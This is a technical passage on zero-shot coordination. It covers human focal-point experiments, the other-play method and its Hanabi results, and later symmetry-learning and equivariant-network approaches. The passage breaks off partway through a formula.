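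Suppose two people have to choose the same wooden block from a pile of twenty. Everyone notices that two blocks are red. A fraction *v* of people also notice that one of the other blocks has an odd grain. Those who notice only colour do best by choosing a red block, and they don't suspect there is anything else to see. Should someone who has noticed the grain choose that block or a red one?

If all noticers take the odd-grained block, each matches with probability *v*, the chance that the partner is also a noticer. If they all ignore the grain and take one of the two red blocks, they match half the time, whoever the partner is. Noticers therefore do better with the odd-grained block when *v* is greater than 1/2. With three red blocks, the threshold would be 1/3.

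This calculation assumes that noticers think alike and change their choices together. A noticer who takes the others' behaviour as fixed might choose differently. If the other noticers take the odd-grained block, taking it too gives a match with probability *v*, while taking a red block gives one with probability (1 − *v*)/2. Switching to red therefore helps only if *v* is below 1/3. When *v* is between 1/3 and 1/2, the noticers could all be taking the odd-grained block and none could gain by switching alone, even though they would match more often if they all took red.

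Blume and Gneezy (2010), in *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge*, tested a similar problem with a disc of five equal sectors, coloured black, white, black, white, white in order around the disc. Both players won a prize if they chose the same sector. Between the two choices, the experimenter could turn the disc to any angle and flip it over, so neither "the top one" nor "the one to the left of the black one" meant the same thing to both players. If both chose a black sector, they matched half the time. If both chose the single white sector between the two black ones, they always matched, but they had to consider both the colours and their arrangement to see that it was unique.

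At the Technion in Israel, 11 of the 30 people who played with a partner chose the enclosed sector on their first attempt. The others might not have seen that it was unique, or might have doubted that their partners would. To separate these explanations, Blume and Gneezy had another 30 people play against themselves. Each person chose a sector, the experimenter marked it out of the person's sight and moved the disc, and the same person tried to choose it again. This time 17 people began with the enclosed sector. The other 13 evidently didn't notice that it was unique or didn't see how that could help, since they had no partner to doubt.

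The difference between 17 and 11 could be chance (*p* = 0.06). The researchers also added 80 students in San Diego who faced essentially the same problem with a partner. Only 18 of them chose the enclosed sector, which made the difference much clearer. Some people seem to see the solution but hold back because they doubt their partner. When the two black sectors were next to each other, the unique sector was the white one opposite them, which was harder to spot. Only 8 of 30 people chose it when playing against themselves, and 4 of 30 did with a partner.

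Practicing alone helped, even without feedback. After playing against themselves on the original disc, 24 of 30 people chose the enclosed sector when they played with a partner. Taking both roles may have forced them to consider how the disc would look to someone seeing it from another angle. Playing with a partner first had no such benefit.

People can also show a partner that they have seen the solution. In another San Diego experiment, one player in each pair could take $6 or play the disc game for a $10 prize. If both players chose black sectors, they would win half the time, so that plan was worth only $5 on average. A player who gave up the $6 had therefore probably seen something better. When the partners knew about the $6, 45 of 77 chose the enclosed sector, compared with 18 of 80 when they didn't know. Partners could not fully rely on this inference, because 15 of the 41 players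 who gave up the $6 went on to choose a black sector.

An agent that ignores only differences that have no fixed meaning on the disc would always choose the enclosed sector. It would have matched 22.5% of the 80 students who did not know about the $6, while an agent that picked a black sector at random would have matched 35%. Among the students who did know, the enclosed sector would have matched 58% and a random black sector about 20%. Both groups saw the same disc and differed only in what they knew about their partners.

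People found the unique option harder to use on more complicated discs. Blume and Gneezy report that in an earlier experiment, nobody chose the unique sector on a disc with nine sectors, two of them marked. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000) also found that people don't always use an optimal strategy just because it is unique. They learned to play optimally when the task was simple and they had little information, but complexity and irrelevant information could prevent them from learning to do so.

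### When structure beats labels

Conflicts of interest between players weaken the effect of labels, but they can make structure more useful because a third option that pays both players equally becomes attractive, as it did in Trento. Bett, Poulsen and Poulsen (2016) found the same thing in games where the unequal options paid one player 6 and the other 7. As Faillo and colleagues report, everyone chose the equal split when it paid 6.5 or 6 each, and 77.8% chose it when it paid only 5 each.

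People may not choose the unique option if it is less fair than the others, even when its label also sets it apart. Crawford and colleagues used pies with three slices, one of which differed from the others in both colour and payoffs. When that slice paid 5 to each player and the others paid 6 to one and 5 to the other, 90% chose it. When it paid 7 and 5 instead, only 29% did, although it was still unique in both colour and payoffs. When the other two slices paid 6 and 7, the figure fell to 7%.

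In neither of these experiments did a label favour one option and the structure another, as would happen if one of the better levers were painted red. In Trento, no circle had a special colour, and in the pies, the special colour marked the slice that was already unique. The disc comes closer to such a test, since the black sectors are easy to see and finding the unique one takes some thought. Most of the 80 students in San Diego who knew nothing special about their partners chose black.

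When all players share one reward, every option pays them equally, so an equal split can't make one stand out. If the unique option pays more than the others, nearly everyone takes it, and players don't need an argument about symmetry to find it. The argument matters when the unique option pays less, as the 0.9 lever does. In that case, people's choices depended heavily on the setting. Most students in Trento chose a different option, while most players in Amsterdam chose the unique one.

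## How does other-play stop an agent from choosing arbitrarily?

Other-play trains an agent to pull the 0.9 lever by making any choice among the nine better levers unreliable. During training, the agent plays with a copy of itself that sees those nine levers under shuffled names, so a plan such as "pull lever 4" fails eight times out of nine. In 2020, the same idea raised the average Hanabi score of separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32 out of 25, though some arbitrary codes remained. The proof that other-play is optimal assumes the players share no labels, which is rarely true of people.

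### How self-play produces private codes

Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest expected return *J*(π¹, π²). When several pairs tie for the highest return, the objective doesn't favor any of them, so which pair the agents learn depends on accidents of training.

Suppose an untrained Hanabi agent happens to play its leftmost card slightly more often after a hint of "blue". Its partner, a copy of itself, then scores slightly better by hinting blue when that card is playable. This makes playing the card after the hint more likely to succeed, and the two habits reinforce each other until "blue" means "play your leftmost card". *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives this code as an example of what self-play agents learn. Another training run starts with different accidents and may end with a different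 code.

In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Hu, Lerer and colleagues tested self-play in a game small enough to check by hand. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by switching a light on or leaving it off, which doesn't affect the score. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. In ten training runs, the agents learned to use the light, but "on" meant "dog" in some runs and "cat" in others. When the researchers paired Alice from one run with Bob from another, the team gained 10 points about half the time and lost 10 the rest. Removing the barrier would have earned the team 5 points with any Bob who guessed the pet he saw.

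A self-play agent therefore does better with a stranger the more the stranger acts like the agent's copy. Yu and colleagues trained 30 Hanabi agents, tried every pairing, and measured how often the new partner would have chosen the same action as the agent's training partner. This measure correlated with the score at 0.87 to 0.91, depending on the training method.

Training with several partners does not necessarily help. Hu and colleagues trained two separate populations of four Hanabi agents. Agents scored about 23.5 with members of their own population and about 20 with members of the other. The two populations used colour hints in very different ways, and the score between them stayed that high mainly because the agents seldom gave colour hints. The researchers also tried level-k reasoning, but after ten levels the best average score between separately trained agents was below 7. They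 noted that these approaches would fail in the lever game too. For example, no level-k player above level 0 would pull the 0.9 lever.

### Relabelling the partner

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries. Each symmetry φ is a set of one-to-one mappings that rename the states, the actions and the observations. The set Φ contains every φ that satisfies three conditions for all states *s* and *s*′, actions *a*, observations *o* and players *i*:

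*P*(φ(*s*′) | φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

*R*(φ(*s*′), φ(*a*), φ(*s*)) = *R*(*s*′, *a*, *s*)

*O*(φ(*o*) | φ(*s*), φ(*a*), *i*) = *O*(*o* | *s*, *a*, *i*)

*P* is the probability of moving to state *s*′, *R* is the reward, and *O* is the probability that player *i* observes *o*. The conditions require the renamed game to have the same transitions, rewards and observations as the original. In the lever game, Φ contains the 9! = 362,880 ways to rearrange the nine better levers, all of which leave the 0.9 lever in place. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 permutations of the colours. A permutation that swaps red and blue must swap them on the cards, in the stacks and in the hints.

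A symmetry also turns one policy into another. The relabelled policy φ(π) does after a relabelled history what π does after the original one:

φ(π)(φ(*a*) | φ(τ)) = π(*a* | τ).

If a policy π plays the leftmost card after a blue hint and the symmetry φ swaps blue and red, then φ(π) plays the leftmost card after a red hint. A policy is equivariant if every symmetry in Φ leaves it unchanged, so relabeling what it observes relabels its actions in the same way.

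Self-play maximises *J*(π¹, π²). Other-play instead maximises the average return when a random symmetry relabels the partner:

π* = arg max E_{φ∼Φ} *J*(π¹, φ(π²)).

Every φ in Φ is equally likely. To see what this does in the lever game, suppose an agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability *p* and the *i*th of the nine others with probability *wᵢ*. Relabelling does not affect how often the partner pulls the 0.9 lever, but it spreads the partner's remaining probability evenly over the others, so each gets (1 − *p*)/9. The average reward is

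0.9*p*² + Σ *wᵢ*(1 − *p*)/9 = 0.9*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9,

because the *wᵢ* add up to 1 − *p*. This is the same U-shaped curve that two strangers face when they choose at random among the nine better levers, and its highest point is at *p* = 1. The individual *wᵢ* have dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by favouring lever 4 over lever 7. A policy that always pulls lever 4 is worth 1 in self-play but only 1/9 in other-play. Always pulling the odd lever is worth 0.9 in both.

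The same calculation rules out the light code in the pet game. Half the relabellings reverse the meaning of the light, so the code wins 10 half the time and loses 10 half the time, averaging 0. Removing the barrier is worth 5 under every relabelling because Bob sees the animal itself.

### Why relabelling one player is enough

The objective relabels only the partner, whereas two real strangers may each have made their own arbitrary choices. Hu and colleagues use two lemmas to prove that relabeling only one player makes no difference.

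The first is that relabelling both players in the same way doesn't change their return:

*J*(π¹, π²) = *J*(φ(π¹), φ(π²)).

If both players swap red and blue throughout, they are playing the same game under different names.

The second is that combining one fixed symmetry with every symmetry in Φ gives back the whole of Φ:

{φ · φ′ : φ′ ∈ Φ} = Φ.

This holds because combining two symmetries gives another symmetry, and each one has an inverse that undoes it. If φ′ is equally likely to be any symmetry, so is φ · φ′.

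Now let π_Φ be the pair of policies in which each player independently draws a symmetry at the start of the game and follows the relabelled policy until the end. Then

E_φ *J*(π¹, φ(π²))

= E_{φ₁,φ₂} *J*(φ₁(π¹), φ₁(φ₂(π²)))

= E_{φ₁,φ₂} *J*(φ₁(π¹), φ₂(π²))

= *J*(π_Φ).

The first step renames φ as φ₂ and uses the first lemma to apply another random symmetry, φ₁, to both players. The second step replaces φ₁ · φ₂ with φ₂ because, by the second lemma, the combination is itself a random symmetry for any given φ₁. The last line is the definition of π_Φ. A policy's other-play value is therefore what two strangers would earn on average if they had learned the same general strategy but made its arbitrary choices independently.

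Hu and colleagues use this result to argue that other-play is the best training method for designers who can't share labels. Without shared labels, a method that might produce π is equally likely to produce any relabelled version of it. The agents will therefore behave like π_Φ for some π, whatever method the designers use, and other-play finds the π for which π_Φ scores highest. If one designer uses other-play, the other can't do better with a different method. Treutlein and colleagues later showed that the argument also requires a unique best policy, which some games don't have.

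### How training works

The training program draws a separate random relabelling for each player at the start of every game. It translates everything a player sees into that player's own labels, and the player's actions back into the game's original labels. The learning algorithm stays the same, so designers can add other-play to any self-play method if they know the symmetries.

Suppose Alice tries to use "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card". The colour she calls blue might really be green, and Bob might see it as yellow. The colours will probably be different again in the next game, so Bob can't learn a special response to any one of them. He can still learn from what the hint reveals about his cards. If it marks a single card in a colour whose stack needs a 3, he knows that the card may be that 3. Relabelling doesn't affect this information because it changes the cards, stacks and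 hints together.

Hu and colleagues ran other-play 30 times in the lever game, and the agents earned 0.9 both in training and with partners from other runs.

### Results in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest learning method for Hanabi self-play. They also tested a version with an auxiliary task of predicting whether each of the agent's own cards is playable, safe to discard, or not known to be either. They trained twelve agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds. Each pair of agents played 10,000 games.

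| Training method | Cross-play, all 12 agents | Cross-play without the worst agent | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.02 | 23.97 |
| SAD with other-play | 15.32 | 18.28 | 23.93 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 17.65 | 21.09 | 24.09 |
| SAD with both | 22.07 | 22.49 | 24.06 |

In Hanabi, other-play greatly improved scores in cross-play and barely lowered them in self-play. Agents in the lever game had to give up a tenth of the reward to become compatible with strangers, but the Hanabi agents evidently had strategies that worked about as well without distinguishing between the colours.

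The auxiliary task alone helped more than other-play alone, even though it doesn't use symmetry. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on what hints literally reveal and on predictions they are confident about. Agents that do this have less need for a code.

A single agent could also have a large effect on the averages, because each agent takes part in a sixth of the pairings. Judging from the averages with and without the worst agent, the worst agent trained with other-play alone averaged about 0.5 points with the other eleven. The worst agent trained with only the auxiliary task did about as badly, while the worst trained with both averaged about 20. Adding other-play to the auxiliary task improved the average by 4.4 points, but by only 1.4 when the worst agent from each group is excluded. Much of the apparent benefit therefore comes from avoiding one very bad agent,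 and twelve agents are too few to rule out luck.

Network design also mattered. Other-play agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, while those with more complex networks developed different strategies and scored lower together. In contrast, Wolski and colleagues found that varying the code made little difference to other-play, but they tested it in a different game and discarded agents that did poorly in self-play. Varying the design also made the test harder for the base method. Hu and colleagues selected a published self-play agent for its good cross-play, and it averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed.

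Other-play does not always improve cross-play in Hanabi. Yu and colleagues added it to three self-play methods, training ten agents for each, and the average cross-play score fell every time, from 14.12 to 11.35 for SAD. The uncertainty in each comparison is large, but all three scores changed in the same direction. All the agents trained for the same fixed period, which may have been too short for those that had to learn under changing labels. As these results show, the objective can be sound even if a particular training run falls well short of its maximum.

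### Codes that relabelling does not remove

Hu and colleagues looked at how the agents responded to each other's hints. The best SAD agent with other-play tended to use a colour hint to tell its partner to keep a card, or to narrow down what a later rank hint meant. Experienced players don't usually play this way, but the researchers found it easy to understand. That agent's worst partner had learned a much stranger convention, in which every colour hint meant "play your fifth card".

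The fifth-card code gives the same instruction whichever colour the player names, so swapping red and blue does not change it. It is therefore equivariant, and other-play does not penalise it. Another agent could use every colour hint to mean "play your first card", and that code would be equivariant too, but the two agents would misunderstand each other whenever one gave a colour hint. The researchers acknowledge in the 2020 paper that secret conventions like this remained possible because their implementation of other-play in Hanabi relabelled only colours.

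Ranks allow more such codes, because the rules distinguish a 1 from a 3 and relabelling doesn't change ranks. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained by other-play that almost always names a card's rank to tell its partner to play it. If the red stack has reached 2 and the partner draws the red 3, the agent hints "3", and a partner who knows the convention plays the card without knowing its colour.

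Naming the colour to mean "play this card" would be just as compatible with the colour symmetry. Researchers trained an agent to do this by giving it an extra reward for colour hints early in training. In the 2021 tests by Hu and colleagues, newly trained other-play agents averaged 21.77 with each other but only 4.05 with the agent that preferred colour hints. Their high score together depended partly on separate runs happening to favour rank hints, which the objective did not require.

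### What if the partner has labels?

The whole optimality argument depends on the designers having no shared labels. Hu and colleagues state this assumption and note that focal points usually come from labels that mean something to people with a shared background.

Treutlein and colleagues turned the assumption into a formal game. Each designer receives the same problem with randomly chosen names and trains a whole team for it. The policies are then translated back into the original problem, where one player from each team plays with the other. Programming an agent to "pull lever 4" doesn't help, because another designer's lever 4 is probably a different lever.

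Suppose that one of the nine better levers is red and both designers know it. If one designer uses other-play, the other still can't do better than using it too, because the first agent always pulls the 0.9 lever, whatever the others look like. But other-play is no longer the best method for them to agree on, because they could have both agents pull the red lever and score 1 instead of 0.9. The difference is much greater in a game where every option has the same reward. Two players who can both name heads can match every time, while two other-play agents choosing between heads and tails match half the time.

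The theorem gives no guarantee when the partner uses another method, such as a person who always pulls the red lever. It shows how well agents could do, setting aside the problem of ties, when their designers can agree on a method but not on names. It supports recommending other-play for an agent working with a person only if the person also avoids arbitrary choices among equivalent options. Hu and colleagues tested the method in a small trial with Hanabi players. They called the results encouraging, but not proof that it would suit every task with people.

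### Later methods

Other-play's 2020 scores are no longer the best for separately trained Hanabi agents, and later methods don't need a list of symmetries. Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret past actions as if a fixed base policy had produced them, so the agent can't rely on private codes. It reached 23.76 in cross-play in 2021. Cui and colleagues retried the level-k idea, which had failed the year before, but trained all the levels at once instead of one after another. Their agents reached 22.14, and another agent trained to play well with all the levels reached 23.29.

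*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes an even simpler change that worked better. It uses ordinary self-play with a larger bonus for keeping the agent's choices random during training, which makes it harder for an early accidental choice to become a code. After training, the agent takes the action to which its policy gives the highest probability. In two-player Hanabi, increasing the bonus fivefold raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score barely changed.

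The bonus can also prevent agents from learning a good strategy that requires precision. In a version of the pet game where removing the barrier carries a penalty of 8, removing it is still the best strategy under the other-play objective, worth 2 compared with 1 for ending the game. But when the bonus was large enough to eliminate the light codes, Alice ended the game because she couldn't rely on a partly random Bob to name the animal he saw.

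Avoiding arbitrary choices is not enough when the game has no unique option. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, two agents had to choose the same one of five interchangeable cards. Agents trained by other-play alone matched no more often than chance, even with their own training partners. The researchers then let each agent see which cards its partner was attending to during seven rounds before the final choice, and trained the agents to attend to the same card. With this change, separately trained agents matched 82% of the time. Two people might settle on a card similarly by following each other's gaze, but the researchers tested the method only with artificial partners.

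## Which differences between options count as arbitrary?

Other-play needs a list of symmetries, so whoever writes the list decides which differences the agent will ignore. In the lever game, the designer must decide whether the agent should ignore the red paint. Designers must make similar decisions about positions, the order of events and the timing of rewards, and people may use any of these to coordinate.

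### Solutions that don't depend on names

Harsanyi and Selten's theory has the two diners choose between Luigi's and Fabio's at random because it requires that a solution not depend on names. If two games differ only in what the players and options are called, they must have the same solution, with the names changed to match. Swapping the two restaurants leaves the dinner problem unchanged, so the solution can't favour either one.

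*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the lever game with four colours. Two players get 12 points each if they match on yellow, blue or green, and 10 each if they match on red, which corresponds to the 0.9 lever. Without red, the players could expect at most 4 points each.

Real payoffs are seldom exactly equal. If the three better colours had payoffs of 11.9, 12 and 12.1, no relabelling would preserve the payoffs, and the colour worth 12.1 would be both unique and best. But as Tewolde and colleagues recount, the economist Eric van Damme argued in 1997 that the slightest uncertainty about the payoffs could be enough reason for both players to choose red. A designer who agrees has to decide how small a payoff difference must be for the agent to ignore it.

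The designer must also decide whether the players are interchangeable. Hu and colleagues' version of other-play keeps each player's role fixed, while the version by Treutlein and colleagues can also swap the players. This matters when two players have just pulled different levers and get another try. With fixed roles, both can go to the lever that player 1 pulled, but interchangeable players can't use this plan because neither can tell who is "player 1".

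### When a first success breaks the tie

Options that look alike at the start of a game may look different later, once the players have a history with some of them. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, the economists Crawford and Haller (1990) studied repeated games between players with identical preferences, and gave examples in which players use precedents as focal points.

*Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) describes a solution for two players with three equally good options. Each player first chooses at random. If they match, both repeat that choice. If they don't, both switch to the one option that neither chose. They match from the second round onwards without needing a shared name for any option.

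In the colour game, this rule would do better in total than choosing red from the fifth round on. Players who follow it can fail to match only in the first round, with probability 2/3, so each loses 8 points on average. Players who choose red earn 2 points less every round than they would by matching on a better colour, so the two plans are level after four rounds. Whether red is the best symmetric choice therefore depends on how long the game lasts.

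With only two options, players who fail to match have no third option to switch to. Haller and Crawford have the players choose at random until they match, and then either repeat the matching choices or alternate between the two options in a fixed pattern. Goyal and Janssen object that the players must then coordinate on whether to repeat or alternate. Both work equally well if the players do the same, so one player might repeat while the other alternates. The same difficulty arises with four options and with six or more.

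People would probably repeat what worked, but what counts as repeating depends on how a player describes the choice. Goyal and Janssen adapt a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which one player calls the options "top" and "bottom" and the other calls them "tottom" and "bop". "Tottom" means top until a certain time and bottom after that, while "bop" means the reverse. If each player keeps choosing the same action by their own description, they stop matching after that time, and each can say that the other changed.

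The words are contrived, but the same problem can arise with ordinary descriptions. Suppose a person and a robot pass each other in a corridor with windows along one side. The person takes the window side and the robot keeps to its right, which is the other side. Later they meet again, each walking in the opposite direction from before. If both repeat what worked, they collide, because the robot's right is now the window side.

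### What a presentation hides or reveals

Players can use both labels and precedents to tell options apart. In *Hidden symmetries and focal points*, Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2013) call the way a game is presented its frame, and represent it by the symmetries that remain once players take the presentation into account. These symmetries must be consistent with the payoffs, so a frame can distinguish options with the same payoffs but can't make options with different payoffs interchangeable. They define a focal point as a combination of strategies that respects the remaining symmetries and is selected by a general norm, meaning one that isn't specific to the game at hand.

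Suppose the norm is to choose the best plan that respects the symmetries. In the lever game, a player who follows this norm picks the 0.9 lever if their frame leaves out the paint and the red lever if their frame includes it. An agent and a person can therefore both follow the norm and still fail to match because their frames differ.

The possible sets of symmetries form a lattice, which means that any two can be combined in two ways. If one frame shows only which lever is red and another shows only which lever is leftmost, one combination shows both facts and the other shows only what the two frames have in common. A person who notices the paint and an agent that registers only position share only the information about payoffs, which again singles out the 0.9 lever.

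Players can also change their frames with experience. *Learning frames* (Daskalova and Vriend, 2021) models players who learn which categories to use from how well each has worked for them. The model reproduced the main patterns in existing data from coordination experiments. It also suggested a trade-off between coarse and fine categories when players are learning.

Even the mathematical format used to write down a game can add or remove symmetries. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers, see each other's choice, and pull again. Each match scores 1 and each miss scores −1. Under other-play, the players choose at random in the first round. If they match, they repeat that lever, because it is the only one both have pulled. If they miss, they choose at random between the two levers they have pulled, and match half the time. Their expected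 score is −0.8 in the first round and 0.1 in the second, for a total of −0.7.

Harsanyi and Selten's theory treats a player as a separate decision-maker after each possible history. A symmetry can then rename the levers in the second round without renaming them in the first, so players can't identify "the lever we both pulled". They have to choose at random again, and their expected total falls to −1.6. Players who must respect all these symmetries could also never learn what each other's messages mean, because a message could get a new name every time.

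Drawing simultaneous choices as a tree of moves raises a related problem, because the tree has to place one player's move first. Sudhölter, Rosenmüller and Peleg (2000), in *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation*, constructed a standard tree that preserves all the symmetries of the original game.

### Repeat or switch?

Other-play lets players use a precedent, but it doesn't always determine how they should use it. Treutlein and colleagues show this with two levers instead of ten. As before, the players pull twice, see each other's first choice, and gain 1 for a match or lose 1 for a mismatch.

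In the first round, the players can only choose at random, which earns 0 on average. If they miss, they choose at random again and average 0 in the second round too. If they match, they can both repeat the lever that worked or both switch to the other one, which is unique because there are only two. Either plan earns 1 in the second round, and the players match in the first round half the time, so each plan averages 0.5 in total. If one player repeats and the other switches, they lose 1 after every first-round match and average −0.5 in total.

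Swapping the names of the levers doesn't turn one plan into the other. A player who repeats lever 1 after a success on it becomes a player who repeats lever 2 after a success on it. Both plans are therefore equivariant and have the highest possible other-play value. For the same reason, other-play doesn't rule out the fifth-card code in Hanabi.

If a fraction *r* of training runs learn to repeat and the rest learn to switch, two separately trained agents earn on average

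½(2*r* − 1)².

This is 0.5 when every run learns the same plan, but 0 when half the runs learn each plan, which is no better than choosing at random in both rounds. In the researchers' experiments, other-play learned both plans equally well.

Their remedy is a tie-breaking function that gives each policy a number that doesn't depend on labels. Each designer trains several policies by other-play and keeps the one with the highest number. The function could favour policies under which a player's actions are more correlated, which would select repeating the same lever. In practice, the researchers used a neural network with random weights, generated from a seed that all the designers share. Before the network scores a game, a program replaces each label with a number showing the order in which it first appeared. Pulling lever 1 twice and pulling lever 2 twice both become "0, 0", while switching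 becomes "0, 1" whichever lever came first.

Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal in their label-free coordination game, where each designer receives the same problem under random names. Two designers who use it get the full other-play value, and neither can gain by switching to another method. In experiments, agents choosing from up to 32 candidate policies came close to this value.

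The researchers nevertheless saw this result as evidence against their formal problem. Zero-shot coordination was meant to do without arbitrary conventions, such as an agreement to pull lever 4. A random network that happens to favour repeating is also an arbitrary convention, because the designers have made an arbitrary choice among policies instead of levers.

In some games, no tie-breaking rule is satisfactory. The researchers built such a game by adding a third round in which player 1 has a separate task, so the players are no longer interchangeable. After a miss in the first round, the best policies under other-play guarantee a match by having one particular player switch levers while the other stays. Their expected total is 2, compared with 1.5 if both players choose at random after a miss. But either player could be the one who switches, and the task provides no basis for choosing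 which. The researchers would prefer the random policy, which other-play never selects because it scores lower. Such problems led them to the stricter interpretation of zero-shot coordination, in which designers share only high-level ideas, though they acknowledge that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

### Learning symmetries from play

So far, a designer has had to supply the symmetries. Finding them automatically can be difficult even when the full rules are known. Tewolde and colleagues prove that for games written as payoff tables, the problem is in general as hard as finding the symmetries of a network of points and lines. The problem is much easier if the symmetries may only swap players, or only swap one player's actions.

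Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, instead learn relabellings from how agents play. They also relax the definition of a symmetry, so that a relabelling need not preserve every rule and reward as long as it turns the best self-play policies into other policies that score just as well.

To make this precise, they consider policies that sometimes make mistakes, and make costly ones less often. After history τ, such a policy chooses action *a* with probability proportional to exp(*Q*(τ, *a*)/α), where *Q* is the return it expects from that action and α controls how random it is. If Π* is the set of policies of this kind with the highest self-play return, the expected return symmetries are

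Φ_ER = {φ : φ(π) ∈ Π* for every π ∈ Π*}.

The mistakes are necessary because a policy that never made any would never reach some situations, and a relabelling could then scramble its responses there without affecting its score.

Expected return symmetries include every ordinary symmetry and some others. In one example, two players who both choose action 0 receive a reward of 1 immediately. If both choose action 1, they receive nothing at first but end up with the same total. Swapping the actions is an expected return symmetry because it exchanges two equally good conventions, but it isn't an ordinary symmetry because it changes when the reward arrives.

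For Hanabi, each agent first trains six self-play policies. It then picks two of the game's 20 actions to swap and, keeping the policies fixed, trains a neural network to rewrite what they observe so that they score as well as possible with the swapped actions. The agent repeats this for 64 of the 190 possible swaps, keeps the 11 relabellings that best preserve the score, and uses them in other-play. Further training encourages the relabellings to work in combination and to undo themselves when applied twice.

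The learned relabellings are only approximate symmetries: they lowered the average score, which exact symmetries would not have done. The baseline policies averaged 24.04. Applying one relabelling to policies not used to train it gave an average of 23.32, and applying three in a row gave 20.94.

Muglich and colleagues compared populations of five agents in Hanabi and in Overcooked V2, a game in which players cook together:

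| Game and training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Hanabi, other-play with all 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Hanabi, other-play with 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |
| Overcooked V2, self-play | 162.33 | 6.74 |
| Overcooked V2, other-play with learned relabellings | 27.81 | 15.8 |

In Hanabi, the learned relabellings improved cross-play far more than the colour permutations did, with almost no loss in self-play. They can swap "play your first card" with "play your fifth card", which no colour permutation can do, so the method can penalise codes that ordinary other-play does not. The result is below the 24.45 that Forkel and colleagues reached by making agents choose more randomly during training.

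The Overcooked result is much weaker. Cross-play scores, which agents earn with unfamiliar partners, more than doubled, but the gap between cross-play and self-play narrowed mostly because self-play scores fell by 83%. The researchers tested only one kitchen layout.

They also tested two small games. In the game with early and late rewards, the method found the swap, although it needed a slight push away from the trivial answer of changing nothing. In a two-round game with three levers, all five agents found exactly the six ways to rearrange the levers. The best policy for that game is Goyal and Janssen's rule for three options. If a match scores 1 and a miss scores 0, the rule earns 1/3 on average in the first round and 1 in the second.

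The two-lever game remains unsolved because no relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch". Muglich and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method, and also that it depends heavily on the policies it learns from.

### Cues that people may need

A larger set of symmetries helps agents trained the same way, but it can make an agent a worse partner for a person. In the game with early and late rewards, a person might well choose the early one because it comes sooner. An agent that treats swapping the two rewards as a symmetry must give both actions equal probability, so it matches that person only half the time. Ordinary other-play doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose the early reward either, since both conventions tie, but it allows the agent to do so every time.

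Whether card positions in Hanabi are interchangeable can depend on a programming detail. If the program closes the gap when a player uses a card and adds the new card at the right, the rightmost card is always the newest, so the positions differ under the rules. If the program instead puts each new card into the gap, the positions are interchangeable, and an agent that respects this symmetry can't have a rule about the leftmost card. It can still have a rule about the newest card if it remembers the order in which the cards arrived. Separate relabelling at every step, as in Harsanyi and Selten's format, would rule out that rule too.

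A person could rely on either cue, and some human Hanabi conventions do depend on a card's position or age. But keeping the cue in the game's description doesn't ensure that an agent will use it as people do. Muglich and colleagues found that the agent with the best cross-play score from their new method often hinted a rank to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Someone new to this code would have no particular reason to read the hint that way.

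*Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (2014) offers some evidence on which rules people find natural in repeated games. It proposes that players settle on strategies that are simple and efficient, meaning that no other strategies would make one player better off without making another worse off, and it reports experiments that support many parts of this theory. In the two-lever game, repeating and switching are equally efficient, so simplicity would have to decide between them. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a shared preference for simplicity could justify repeating.

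A designer only needs to know whether most people repeat or switch after a success. If a fraction *r* of people repeat, an agent that repeats earns *r* − 0.5 with them on average and one that switches earns 0.5 − *r*, so repeating is better when *r* is above 0.5. Other-play allows both policies, so the designer can keep the one that earns more with people.

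## Can symmetry be built into the network itself?

Other-play trains an agent on relabelled games so that it learns to ignore the labels, but it may learn this only partly. A designer can instead build the network so that relabelling its inputs always relabels its outputs in the same way. In Hanabi, this made separately trained agents somewhat more compatible. However, building in symmetry doesn't determine which of many symmetric conventions an agent learns.

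### Invariant and equivariant policies

Suppose an agent sees a red or blue card and then presses a red, blue or grey button. The symmetry swaps red and blue on both the cards and the buttons, and leaves grey alone. A policy is invariant if swapping the card's colour doesn't change what the agent does. It is equivariant if swapping the card's colour also swaps red and blue in the agent's choice of button.

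"Always press grey" is both invariant and equivariant, like always pulling the 0.9 lever. "Always press red" is invariant, because the agent ignores the card, but it isn't equivariant, because after the swap the agent would have to press blue. "Press the button that matches the card" and "press the button of the other colour" are both equivariant but not invariant. Neither of the last two rules favours red over blue, but a partner who expects one will misread an agent that follows the other.

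### Averaging over relabelled inputs

Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, made Hanabi agents equivariant with a method they call the equivariant coordinator. Its main part is the symmetrizer, which turns any network ψ into an equivariant one:

S(ψ)(*x*) = (1/|*G*|) Σ_{g∈G} *K*_g⁻¹ ψ(*L*_g *x*).

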